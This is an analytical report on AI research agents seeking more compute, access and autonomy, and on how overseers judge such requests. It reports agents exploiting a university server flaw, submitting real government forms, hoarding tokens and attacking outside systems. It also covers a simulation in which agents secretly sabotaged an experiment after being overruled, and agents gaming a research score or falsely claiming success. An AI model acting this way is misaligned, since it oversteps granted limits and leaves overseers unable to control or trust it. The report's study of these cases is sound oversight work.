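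### Anthropic's review of Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its web-fetching tool. The table gives cases from ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese news article about the review.

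| Model | Task | Obstacle or limit | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Run a scientific analysis | A university's public analysis tool returned an error | Exploited a flaw in the website and ran the calculation on the university's server |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Obtain data from a website | The site required users to accept a data-use agreement | Accepted the agreement itself and took the data |
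| An unreleased research model | Complete a government application form in a test | The form prepared for the test would not open | Went to the real application site and submitted a form there |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fill in a form | An instruction not to make the final submission | Submitted it, expecting another confirmation page |

ITmedia doesn't mention the agent asking permission in any of these cases. Anthropic found them while reviewing records of its models' work. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to web searches, training environments and internal use. Nobody stopped the agents at the time. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal effects outside the company, and considers them much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. Some involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies.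 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to ITmedia, this will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work.

The first two cases are the closest to research work. A scientist whose university tool had failed could write to the people who run it, or report that the analysis was impossible for now. Claude instead used a computer in a way it had no permission to. It took compute, though only a little, and apparently only for the assigned analysis. The data-use agreement is less clear-cut. Someone who sends an agent to fetch data may expect it to click through the terms, but by accepting them the agent made a promise that a person or company would have to keep.

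Credentials are more worrying for an agent to collect, because they can be useful long after the task that required them. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage". Such tokens let a program into a system much as a password does. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic also found that the model was sometimes too eager in coding and computer-use tasks, took risky actions without asking for permission, and on rare occasions sent unauthorised emails to get a task done. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". An agent could collect tokens to reach the files it needs for a task, or to gain lasting access. NDTV's account doesn't cover what the model did with the tokens afterwards, which would help to distinguish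 between these motives.

In the cybersecurity incidents, such behaviour went unnoticed for months. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing the records of those tests until July 23, 2026. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

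### After an overseer says no

An overseer who refuses a request also needs to know whether the agent will accept the refusal. Lynch and colleagues tested a related situation in simulations played out by another AI model. The agent was the main research assistant on an invented alignment project and had worked on it for two months. The team planned to train a model in a way that would remove some of its internal representations of introspection. The agent learned from the project's messages that it had objected twice, arguing that the training would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead had replied that the decision was final and had restricted the agent's right to post in the discussion.

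Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Summed across models, their results show that the agent blocked or altered the work without authorisation in 100 of the 240 runs. It told the team what it had done in 88 of those runs and hid its action in the other 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of the hidden cases. In the hidden case they describe most fully, the agent secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

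Claude Opus 4.7 intervened in 2 of its 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 19. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because 20 runs are too few and they used some models more than others when adjusting the scenario to draw out failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test made little visible difference to how often it did so.

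The agents were acting on a moral objection, which may be a stronger reason to defy a project lead than a slow experiment is. The objections were part of an invented history, so the simulation doesn't show how often agents object before they act. Still, it shows that an agent may disregard the answer even after raising a disagreement openly. If the team in the running example turned down the request for 512 processors, it would still need to check that the agent kept to its 64.

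### Direct cases of a request for more

No published account of the incidents above describes an agent openly arguing for more compute, access or autonomy to speed up its research. The simulated objections come closest, but they concerned what the team was doing to a model and didn't ask for more of any of these.

The people who compiled these accounts were looking for agents that had done something wrong, and an open request doesn't break a rule, so that zero doesn't show how often agents make such requests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue with 44 entries so far, includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. An agent that asked for 448 more processors and accepted a refusal would not be included. Such requests may be common in companies' internal messages, particularly where developers train models to ask. To count them, a company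 would have to search those messages for requests rather than violations, and record each request, the agent's reason for it and what the agent did after the answer.

### Acquisition or misunderstanding

The agents in these incidents may have sought resources and freedom because these help them reach their goals, or they may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In the first case, we would expect them to gather more than the task needs, keep it afterwards and sometimes hide what they did. In the second, we would expect them to stay close to the task, not try to hide anything, and change their behaviour once someone explains the limit.

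Some cases clearly involve misunderstanding. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form because it wrongly expected another page. SecurityWeek reports that a Claude model attacked outside systems during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident Anthropic has examined. The model treated those systems as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. When asked afterwards, it consistently said it had believed its actions were authorised. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but this one matches the reasoning recorded at the time. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget, a limit that took effect regardless of whether the model understood its other limits.

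Misunderstanding can't explain all the incidents. Of the 44 in the online catalogue, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and an agent that thinks it has permission has little reason to conceal its actions. The catalogue covers only deliberate breaches, so that proportion doesn't apply to agents' mistakes in general, but the deception does show that some agents knew they had gone too far. ROME's mining is the best evidence for acquisition, since it had nothing to do with the assigned work. The tokens that Opus 4.6 collected could be explained by either misunderstanding or acquisition.

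Many of the remaining cases fit neither reading well. The agent that ran its calculation on a university's server was apparently pursuing only the result, so it wasn't building up resources. But it had to find and exploit a flaw to get that result, which is hard to explain as confusion about what the university allowed. It seems to have treated the obstacle as another problem to solve. thezvi similarly describes OpenAI's model as circumventing restrictions to complete its assigned task. These agents most resemble the over-eager agent described earlier.

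An overseer's remedy depends on why the agent exceeded the limit. A clearer statement of the limit should help an agent that misunderstood it, but may do little for one that knows the limit and puts the task first. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving agents a task they can't finish within a plainly stated limit, and a person who will answer requests. An agent that had only been confused should then ask that person or report that it can't finish. In the published incidents, it is often unclear whether the agent had anyone to ask.

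## How much faster the research would really go

When an agent asks openly for looser limits, the overseer can check the benefit it promises. The agent in the running example promises to finish about seven times faster with 512 processors and no advance approvals. The overseer can work out how much each change would contribute to that speedup.

If each approval takes an hour, forty day-long runs done in pairs take 480 hours of running and 20 hours of waiting for the engineer. With 512 processors and an approval for each batch of sixteen, they take 72 hours of running and 3 of waiting. Dropping the approvals too would save only those 3 hours, or 4% of the remaining time, so nearly all the promised speed comes from the processors. The agent also doesn't need all 512, because with 448 it could do fourteen runs at once and still finish in three batches.

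### Time spent waiting for people

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much a whole job gains when one part of it speeds up. If the part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if the part comes to take no time at all, the whole job can't become more than 1/(1 − p) times faster.

Anthropic estimates that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Enough autonomy to remove all that waiting would make a session 1/0.2 = 5 times faster. It would speed up the whole project less, because sessions are only part of the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the project ends. Suppose sessions make up 40% of that path, and training runs, meetings and people's decisions make up the rest. The project would then go 1/(0.6 + 0.4/5), or about 1.5,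 times faster, so a ten-week project would take about seven weeks.

The 80% may also refer only to delays. Pistillo and colleagues quote it as a share of session time, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of session delays come from agents waiting for people. If delays took up half of a session, waiting for people would take up 40% of it. Removing that waiting would make the session about 1.7 times faster and the project only 1.2 times faster. An overseer would do better to measure the waiting in the project at hand, which should be possible from the agent's logs.

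Dropping approvals wouldn't remove all the waiting. An agent may also be waiting for its next assignment, or for someone to say which of two results matters more, and the person it needs may be busy with a more urgent session. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that in August 2026 agents in Anthropic's research organisations worked 19 hours for every hour that people worked. That leaves people just over three minutes for each hour of agent work. An agent that no longer stops for approval will produce more for the same people to read afterwards, so some of the delay may just come later.

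Some approvals save time. If an engineer's one-hour check prevents a faulty batch from wasting a day, it saves time overall as long as it catches such a fault in more than one batch in 24. It should easily catch that many when the agent is unreliable at launching runs, as OpenAI's agents were in the company's own figures. A faulty batch of sixteen runs also wastes eight times as much compute as a faulty batch of two.

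### Returns to more processors

For a fixed list of independent runs, eight times as many processors give nearly eight times the speed, until all the runs are going at once. But the company wants findings, which usually grow more slowly than the number of runs. Researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first, and experiments that run side by side often duplicate one another. A simple model of these diminishing returns is:

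findings per week = constant × C^a

Here C is compute and a is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how eight times the compute would affect a project that now needs twenty days to reach its finding. The exponents are illustrative, not measured.

| Exponent a | Gain in findings per week | Days to reach the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.0 times | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 times | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 7.1 |
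| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 10.7 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, applies a similar exponent to research effort as a whole and calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When the parameter is below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

Running more experiments at once also gives the agent fewer chances to use earlier results when planning later ones. It can revise its plan nineteen times if it does its forty runs in pairs, but only twice if it does them in batches of sixteen. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models choose experiments, that more hours on one processor allow more rounds of learning, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. With larger batches, the agent may therefore need more than forty runs to learn as much. This doesn't apply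 if the forty runs were fixed from the start and none depends on another.

Economists have tried to measure how far thinking can replace compute in AI research. They use a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so careful planning can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds the work back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into research effort F as follows:

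F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. If γ is one half and the work starts with equal amounts of each, eight times the compute with no extra labour gives 3.9 times the effort when σ is 2.58, and 1.8 times when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited compute could only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their main model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes. A second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically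 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra large experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that research compute was always a third of training compute at all four companies. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. And they studied whole companies staffed by people, so neither estimate applies directly to one agent's project.

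The dispute still matters when an agent asks for more compute. If compute and thinking are complements, and an agent can think of far more experiments than it can run, extra processors may speed it up a great deal until something else runs short, such as people's time to review the results. If the two are substitutes, refusing the request slows the research less, because the agent can plan its experiments more carefully. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something like this by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. Its estimated compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%.

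All of this assumes that compute is what limits the agent, which it may not be, as the Princeton-led test suggested.

### Which bottleneck access removes

Wider access speeds up research only if a lack of access is holding it up. The agent in the example already has its code and training data on the cluster. An internet connection would save it almost no time, because the processors limit its speed. For an agent that lacks a dataset its experiment needs, the same connection could make the experiment possible. Amdahl's law can't be used to calculate that benefit, because without the dataset the experiment would never finish.

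*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages that could slow AI research: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training models and for running them. An overseer can ask which of these shortages the requested access would ease. A password to another team's storage might provide data. Permission to write to the company's main code might save an engineer the work of copying changes across, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for processors.

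In research outside AI companies, the step where AI is used most may not be the one that matters most to the result. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Scientists in an accompanying survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on analysis. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did all of it instantly would make their work at most 1.4 times faster. Access to a better analysis system could therefore help scientists every day but speed up their research only a little.

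If an agent lacks only one dataset, a single download saves as much time as a standing connection would. The connection saves more only if the agent will need many files that nobody can name in advance.

### What past speed-ups measure

An agent could support its promise of faster research with figures from earlier work, but these often measure output rather than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

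Comparing the time a task takes with and without AI avoids that problem but brings another. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) defines a "time savings factor" as the estimated time for a task without AI divided by the estimated time with it. The time without AI is hypothetical, since nobody did the task that way. Some of the tasks may not have been worth doing by hand, and finishing those quickly doesn't finish the project any sooner. A tenfold speedup on one task may also speed up the whole project only slightly, as Amdahl's law shows.

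Failures also reduce the gain. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic revised its forecasts after analysing how often Claude fails in real use. The agent in the example assumed all forty runs would work. If a quarter of its attempts failed and it had to repeat them, it would need about 53 runs on average, or four batches instead of three.

### Nine agents and a score to raise

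In one of the best-known demonstrations of fast automated research, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem from alignment research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the problem imitates this by using labels from a small, weak language model to train a stronger one. The goal is to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

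The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered":

score = (result with weak labels − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means the strong model gets 64.6% right, and a score of 0.97 means it gets 79.4% right.

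Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, where it could propose ideas, write code, train models, submit predictions for scoring, and share findings and code with the others. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of preferences between chat answers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model calls.

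The gap between the scores is impressive but only a rough measure of speed, because the agents put in many more hours and were free to invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The people also helped the agents by assigning each a different research direction. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without assigned directions, most soon settled on the same few ideas, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. This is the duplication that causes diminishing returns, and it suggests adding agents helps less when nobody divides up the work.

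Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but their experiment doesn't test this. Eight hundred agents working for one hour each would also add up to 800 agent-hours, yet they might not make the same progress. A single training run in this study could take up to two hours, and the agents built on earlier results.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

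- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could label answers without using the weak model.
- On coding questions, they wrote and ran tests to find out which solutions worked, which again bypassed both models.
- They trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best, and used it to train the next generation.
- They changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

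None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. An overseer who judged progress by the score alone would have mistaken some of these tricks for faster research.

The 0.97 comes from the chat data, which Wen and colleagues chose because it was harder to game. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. Trying the methods on other data is a better check. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

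Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' best methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, and note that they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. One attempt with one method can't show that the agents' findings don't transfer, but it also doesn't support a claim that five days of fast research on small models saved any time on the large one.

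### Whether agents can judge their own work

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* gave its agents a number to improve. Earlier agents with less guidance often misjudged how well their research was going. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, followed four attempts by models from 2025 to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Three failed while running or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at a conference requiring AI systems as first authors.

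Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring faults. The agents fell back on familiar tools and data formats, replaced hard methods with simpler ones, lost track of earlier decisions, declared success despite clear failures, lacked practical knowledge of the field, and designed weak experiments. Several of these faults matter when a system promises faster research. In one project, the system recommended an approach that it wrongly judged feasible within six hours on one processor. After completing only 1% of the training steps, the agent switched to a simpler method that it called "vastly more efficient". The new program would finish sooner, but it no longer tested the original idea.

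The agents also tended to evaluate experiments from their own summary reports, which emphasised the good news, rather than from the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please people causes some of this optimism. Their work shows what can go wrong, but they observed only four projects and didn't count how often each fault occurred. Newer models may well do better.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested newer models. They created eight research problems in which the model being tested only designs experiments and interprets their results. Another agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a processor made for AI work, for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached results comparable to the best human attempt with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An overseer can no longer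 assume that a person would choose experiments better, at least on short problems with a clear score.

Many research problems have no such score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from the models. Opus 5.0's compute efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 may also understate how the model would compare with experts working without them.

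Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored single-run improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The agent in the example could make the same mistake if it compared two orders of training data with one run each. It might finish in three days and recommend a change that does nothing.

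Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project. Simply predicting that each score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608, on a scale where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

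*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose small experiments based on seven papers about language processing, forecast whether each would pass a threshold, and rank them. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' forecasts were better than using the average pass rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the registered plans. The models' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable ones more often than random picks would be, but Kanke couldn't show that they beat taking the experiment each model wrote down first.

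An overseer has little reason to assume that an agent can forecast its project's prospects more accurately than a fresh copy of it could. Getting a second forecast from a copy is easy, though the copy may make the same mistakes.

These experiments tested predictions of scores and pass marks. A request for more compute depends on a different prediction, which is how much sooner the project would end with the extra compute. The most direct evidence would be the agent's own track record. If its last ten projects took twice as long as it had predicted, the overseer could double a three-day estimate to six. The record would be less useful if those projects were smaller or ran on fewer processors.

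### When nobody can check the result quickly

Agents can save the most time where checking a result is quick and reliable. For example, a test can show within minutes whether a model has become better at answering a fixed set of questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of alignment research can't be checked as quickly or reliably. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what these imply about the model they care about.

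Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that people make systematic errors in judging them. An agent that learns from people's approval learns to produce work that looks right to them, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be those they are least likely to notice. It may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can tell that someone is checking whether it secretly pursues its own aims.

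More experiments don't necessarily help, because they may all share a mistake. Suppose each of five safety tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. If they all rest on the same wrong assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. A grant that lets them run fifty tests instead of five may therefore make a safety report much longer without making it much more reliable.

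In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment the company might release a dangerous model before that happens. Human researchers also make undetected mistakes, and the paper gives an argument, but no measurements, for its claim that agents' mistakes will be harder to find. But overclaiming is already common when agents face tasks they can't complete. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

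Estimates of how long the research will take should therefore include the time needed to check it. If a safety study takes ten days to run and ten to check, running the experiments in one day cuts the total from 20 days to 11, so the study as a whole goes 1.8 times faster, not ten times. If the agent also produces three times as much evidence and people need three times as long to check it, the study takes 31 days, and granting the agent's request has slowed it down.

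## Why overseers tend to say yes

The engineer in the running example could lend the agent more processors and go on approving each batch, since the approvals would take only three hours. But several pressures make it easier to grant the whole request. Their combined strength is hard to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures about their research agents but not about how often staff agree to such requests. Most of the evidence comes from economic theory and from experiments in which people took advice from AI on other matters.

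### The cost of waiting

A company that slows its research may fall behind its rivals. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this risk grows as agents take over more of the work, because the steps people still do hold up everything else. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a person one day, and an agent finishes any stage almost instantly. Handing over the first stage cuts the project from ten days to nine, making it about 1.1 times as fast. Once people do only two stages, handing over one of them cuts the project from two days to one and doubles its speed. Each handover saves one day, but the last human approvals seem to slow the project the most because they take up a larger share of the remaining time.

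Delay matters most if an early lead can become permanent. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic, which expects that an advantage at the point where models help build their successors could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". This is a forecast, but an overseer who believes it may think the company can never recover from a three-week delay.

People at AI companies have said publicly that the pace worries them. In an essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the essay on the same day as its figures on how much work its agents were doing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff may seek an agreement between companies because they expect any company that slows down alone to lose ground.

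Competition has also affected formal commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin. One is that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Another is that the company said "you can't do safety from second place".

Time pressure probably does more to weaken human approval and monitoring than to enlarge compute budgets. Processors that go to one team aren't available to another, so somebody in the company usually has a reason to object when an agent asks for 448 more. No other team loses anything when the engineer stops approving batches. The schedule shortens by three hours at once, whereas a fault the engineer would have caught may surface months later, if at all.

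Less monitoring can look like a way to get more compute. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. At that rate, every 100 processors running agents need another 20 to monitor them, so an agent could truthfully argue that switching off the monitor would free a sixth of the total.

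### Dependence on the agents

In a survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research staff, the median respondent would trade 30% of their team's compute for three more months of coding agents, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This gives some idea of how much teams depend on the agents, because compute limits progress in the field and nearly a third of it is a lot to give up. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that an AI company with all the most brilliant people in the world but a hundredth of its current compute would probably achieve less than its existing staff do today.

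The question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up any processors. It was also about losing the agents altogether, whereas an agent with 64 processors still has those 64 if an overseer refuses its request for more. If it requests 448 more, the relevant comparison is between what it would achieve with them and what another project would achieve with them. Suppose its team has 2,000 processors and would give up 600 of them to keep its agents. The request for 448 may then seem worth granting, even though the team would keep its agents if it refused.

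Dependence matters more when nobody else can do the work or judge the request. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that traffic fell on an internal channel where OpenAI's researchers asked colleagues for help, and that one team closed its human-staffed support sessions. Anthropic found a similar change when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. Staff now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have taken to colleagues, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

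An engineer who no longer discusses problems with colleagues may have only the agent to ask whether it needs more processors. Taking over the work is also harder for someone who runs many agents. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. If one of sixteen agents says it can't continue without wider access, approving the request takes much less time than learning enough to continue the project by hand.

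### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

Economists have studied the same difficulty between managers and staff. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who lacks the information to judge a proposal may lose real authority while keeping formal authority.

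In their model, the manager and a subordinate each put effort into learning about the options. Applied to a research agent, let E be the chance that the overseer learns enough to choose well, and e the chance that the agent does. An informed overseer picks the option that is best for the team, which brings a benefit B. If only the agent is informed, the overseer approves its favourite option, which brings the team αB on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agent's preferences match the team's. If neither is informed, nothing changes and the benefit is zero. Before subtracting the cost of the overseer's effort, the expected benefit is:

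E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

The agent's choice takes effect in a share (1 − E) × e of decisions, where E is the share of requests the overseer can examine and e is how often the agent is informed. If the overseer can examine one request in four and the agent is informed 90% of the time, the agent in effect decides 67.5% of requests. If the overseer has time for only one in ten, the agent decides 81%.

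An overseer can hand over this much control without being careless. Becoming informed is worth B × (1 − eα) more to the overseer than relying on the agent. With α at 0.9, that is 0.55B if the agent is informed half the time, but only 0.19B if it is informed 90% of the time. As the agent gets better at the work, the overseer has less reason to check it. Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in this arrangement, because subordinates put more effort into finding good options when they expect to be overruled less often.

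This reasoning holds only if the agent's preferred option is, on average, better for the team than doing nothing. An overseer who suspects that the option could do serious damage may do better to refuse anything nobody has examined. The overseer also needs a value for α to do the calculation, and the requesting agent is a poor source for it.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an adviser who knows a fact that the decision-maker can't check, and who can say anything about it without penalty. They proved that the adviser's messages can't be fully precise unless the two want the same thing, and that the best achievable advice grows vaguer as their interests move apart.

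Suppose an agent knows how many extra processors would be best for the team, and the engineer knows only that any number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. The engineer wants to grant the best number, but the agent always wants 100 more. For each of them, the loss from a wrong number grows with the square of its distance from the number they want. If the engineer believed exact figures, the agent would ask for 400 when the best number was 300. An engineer who expected this would subtract 100, so the agent would ask for 500, and soon the engineer could learn nothing from an exact figure.

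The agent can still credibly say whether the best number is below or above 300. The engineer then grants the middle of the reported range, either 150 or 650. If 200 is best for the team, the agent wants 300, which is closer to 150 than to 650, so it truthfully reports the lower range. If 300 is best, the agent wants 400, which is equally far from both grants, so the boundary falls there. The table shows the most informative advice possible for different gaps between what the agent wants and what is best for the team. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the grant and the best number.

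| Extra processors the agent wants | Ranges it can credibly report | Grants | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | The exact number | 0 |
| 50 | Below 133, 133 to 467, above 467 | 67, 300 or 733 | 126 |
| 100 | Below 300, above 300 | 150 or 650 | 176 |
| 250 or more | None | 500 | 289 |

The average grant is 500 in every row, which is also the average of what would be best. A bias that the engineer knows about therefore makes grants less accurate but no larger on average. The agent gets too much when the engineer underestimates its bias. In the third row, an engineer who took every figure at face value would grant 100 processors too many nearly every time.

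The result applies only to claims that the engineer can't check. Anyone can confirm that forty runs remain and that each needs 32 processors. A claim that the most promising follow-up experiment needs another 300 is much harder to check. An overseer can reduce the problem by basing the grant on claims that can be checked.

### How far an agent's advice moves people

In those models, overseers give an agent's advice the weight it deserves, but people may give it more. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much an AI agent influences experts when more than one answer is reasonable.

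In a study that the blogger Stephen Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*, 50 professionals who use data to work out cause and effect analysed an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code and had to recommend whether the programme should continue. To do this, they had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, whether to assess all members or only the farms that had enrolled, how to compare farms, and how to weight the data.

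For each question, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its side, under instructions not to distort the data and to back down if the evidence went against it. Because chance decided which side each agent took, a consistent difference between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options must come from the agents.

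The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, their choices would have matched its option about half the time. According to the Obozrevatel news article *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the rate ranged from 81% for which farms to assess to 92% for how to measure productivity. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued its case changed their minds 60% of the time if it disagreed with them and 6% of the time if it agreed.

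The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis the effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary, adds that this came from a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than the more common two-tailed test. By this stage the analysts had their own numerical results and a target of a 3–4% rise in productivity to compare them with.

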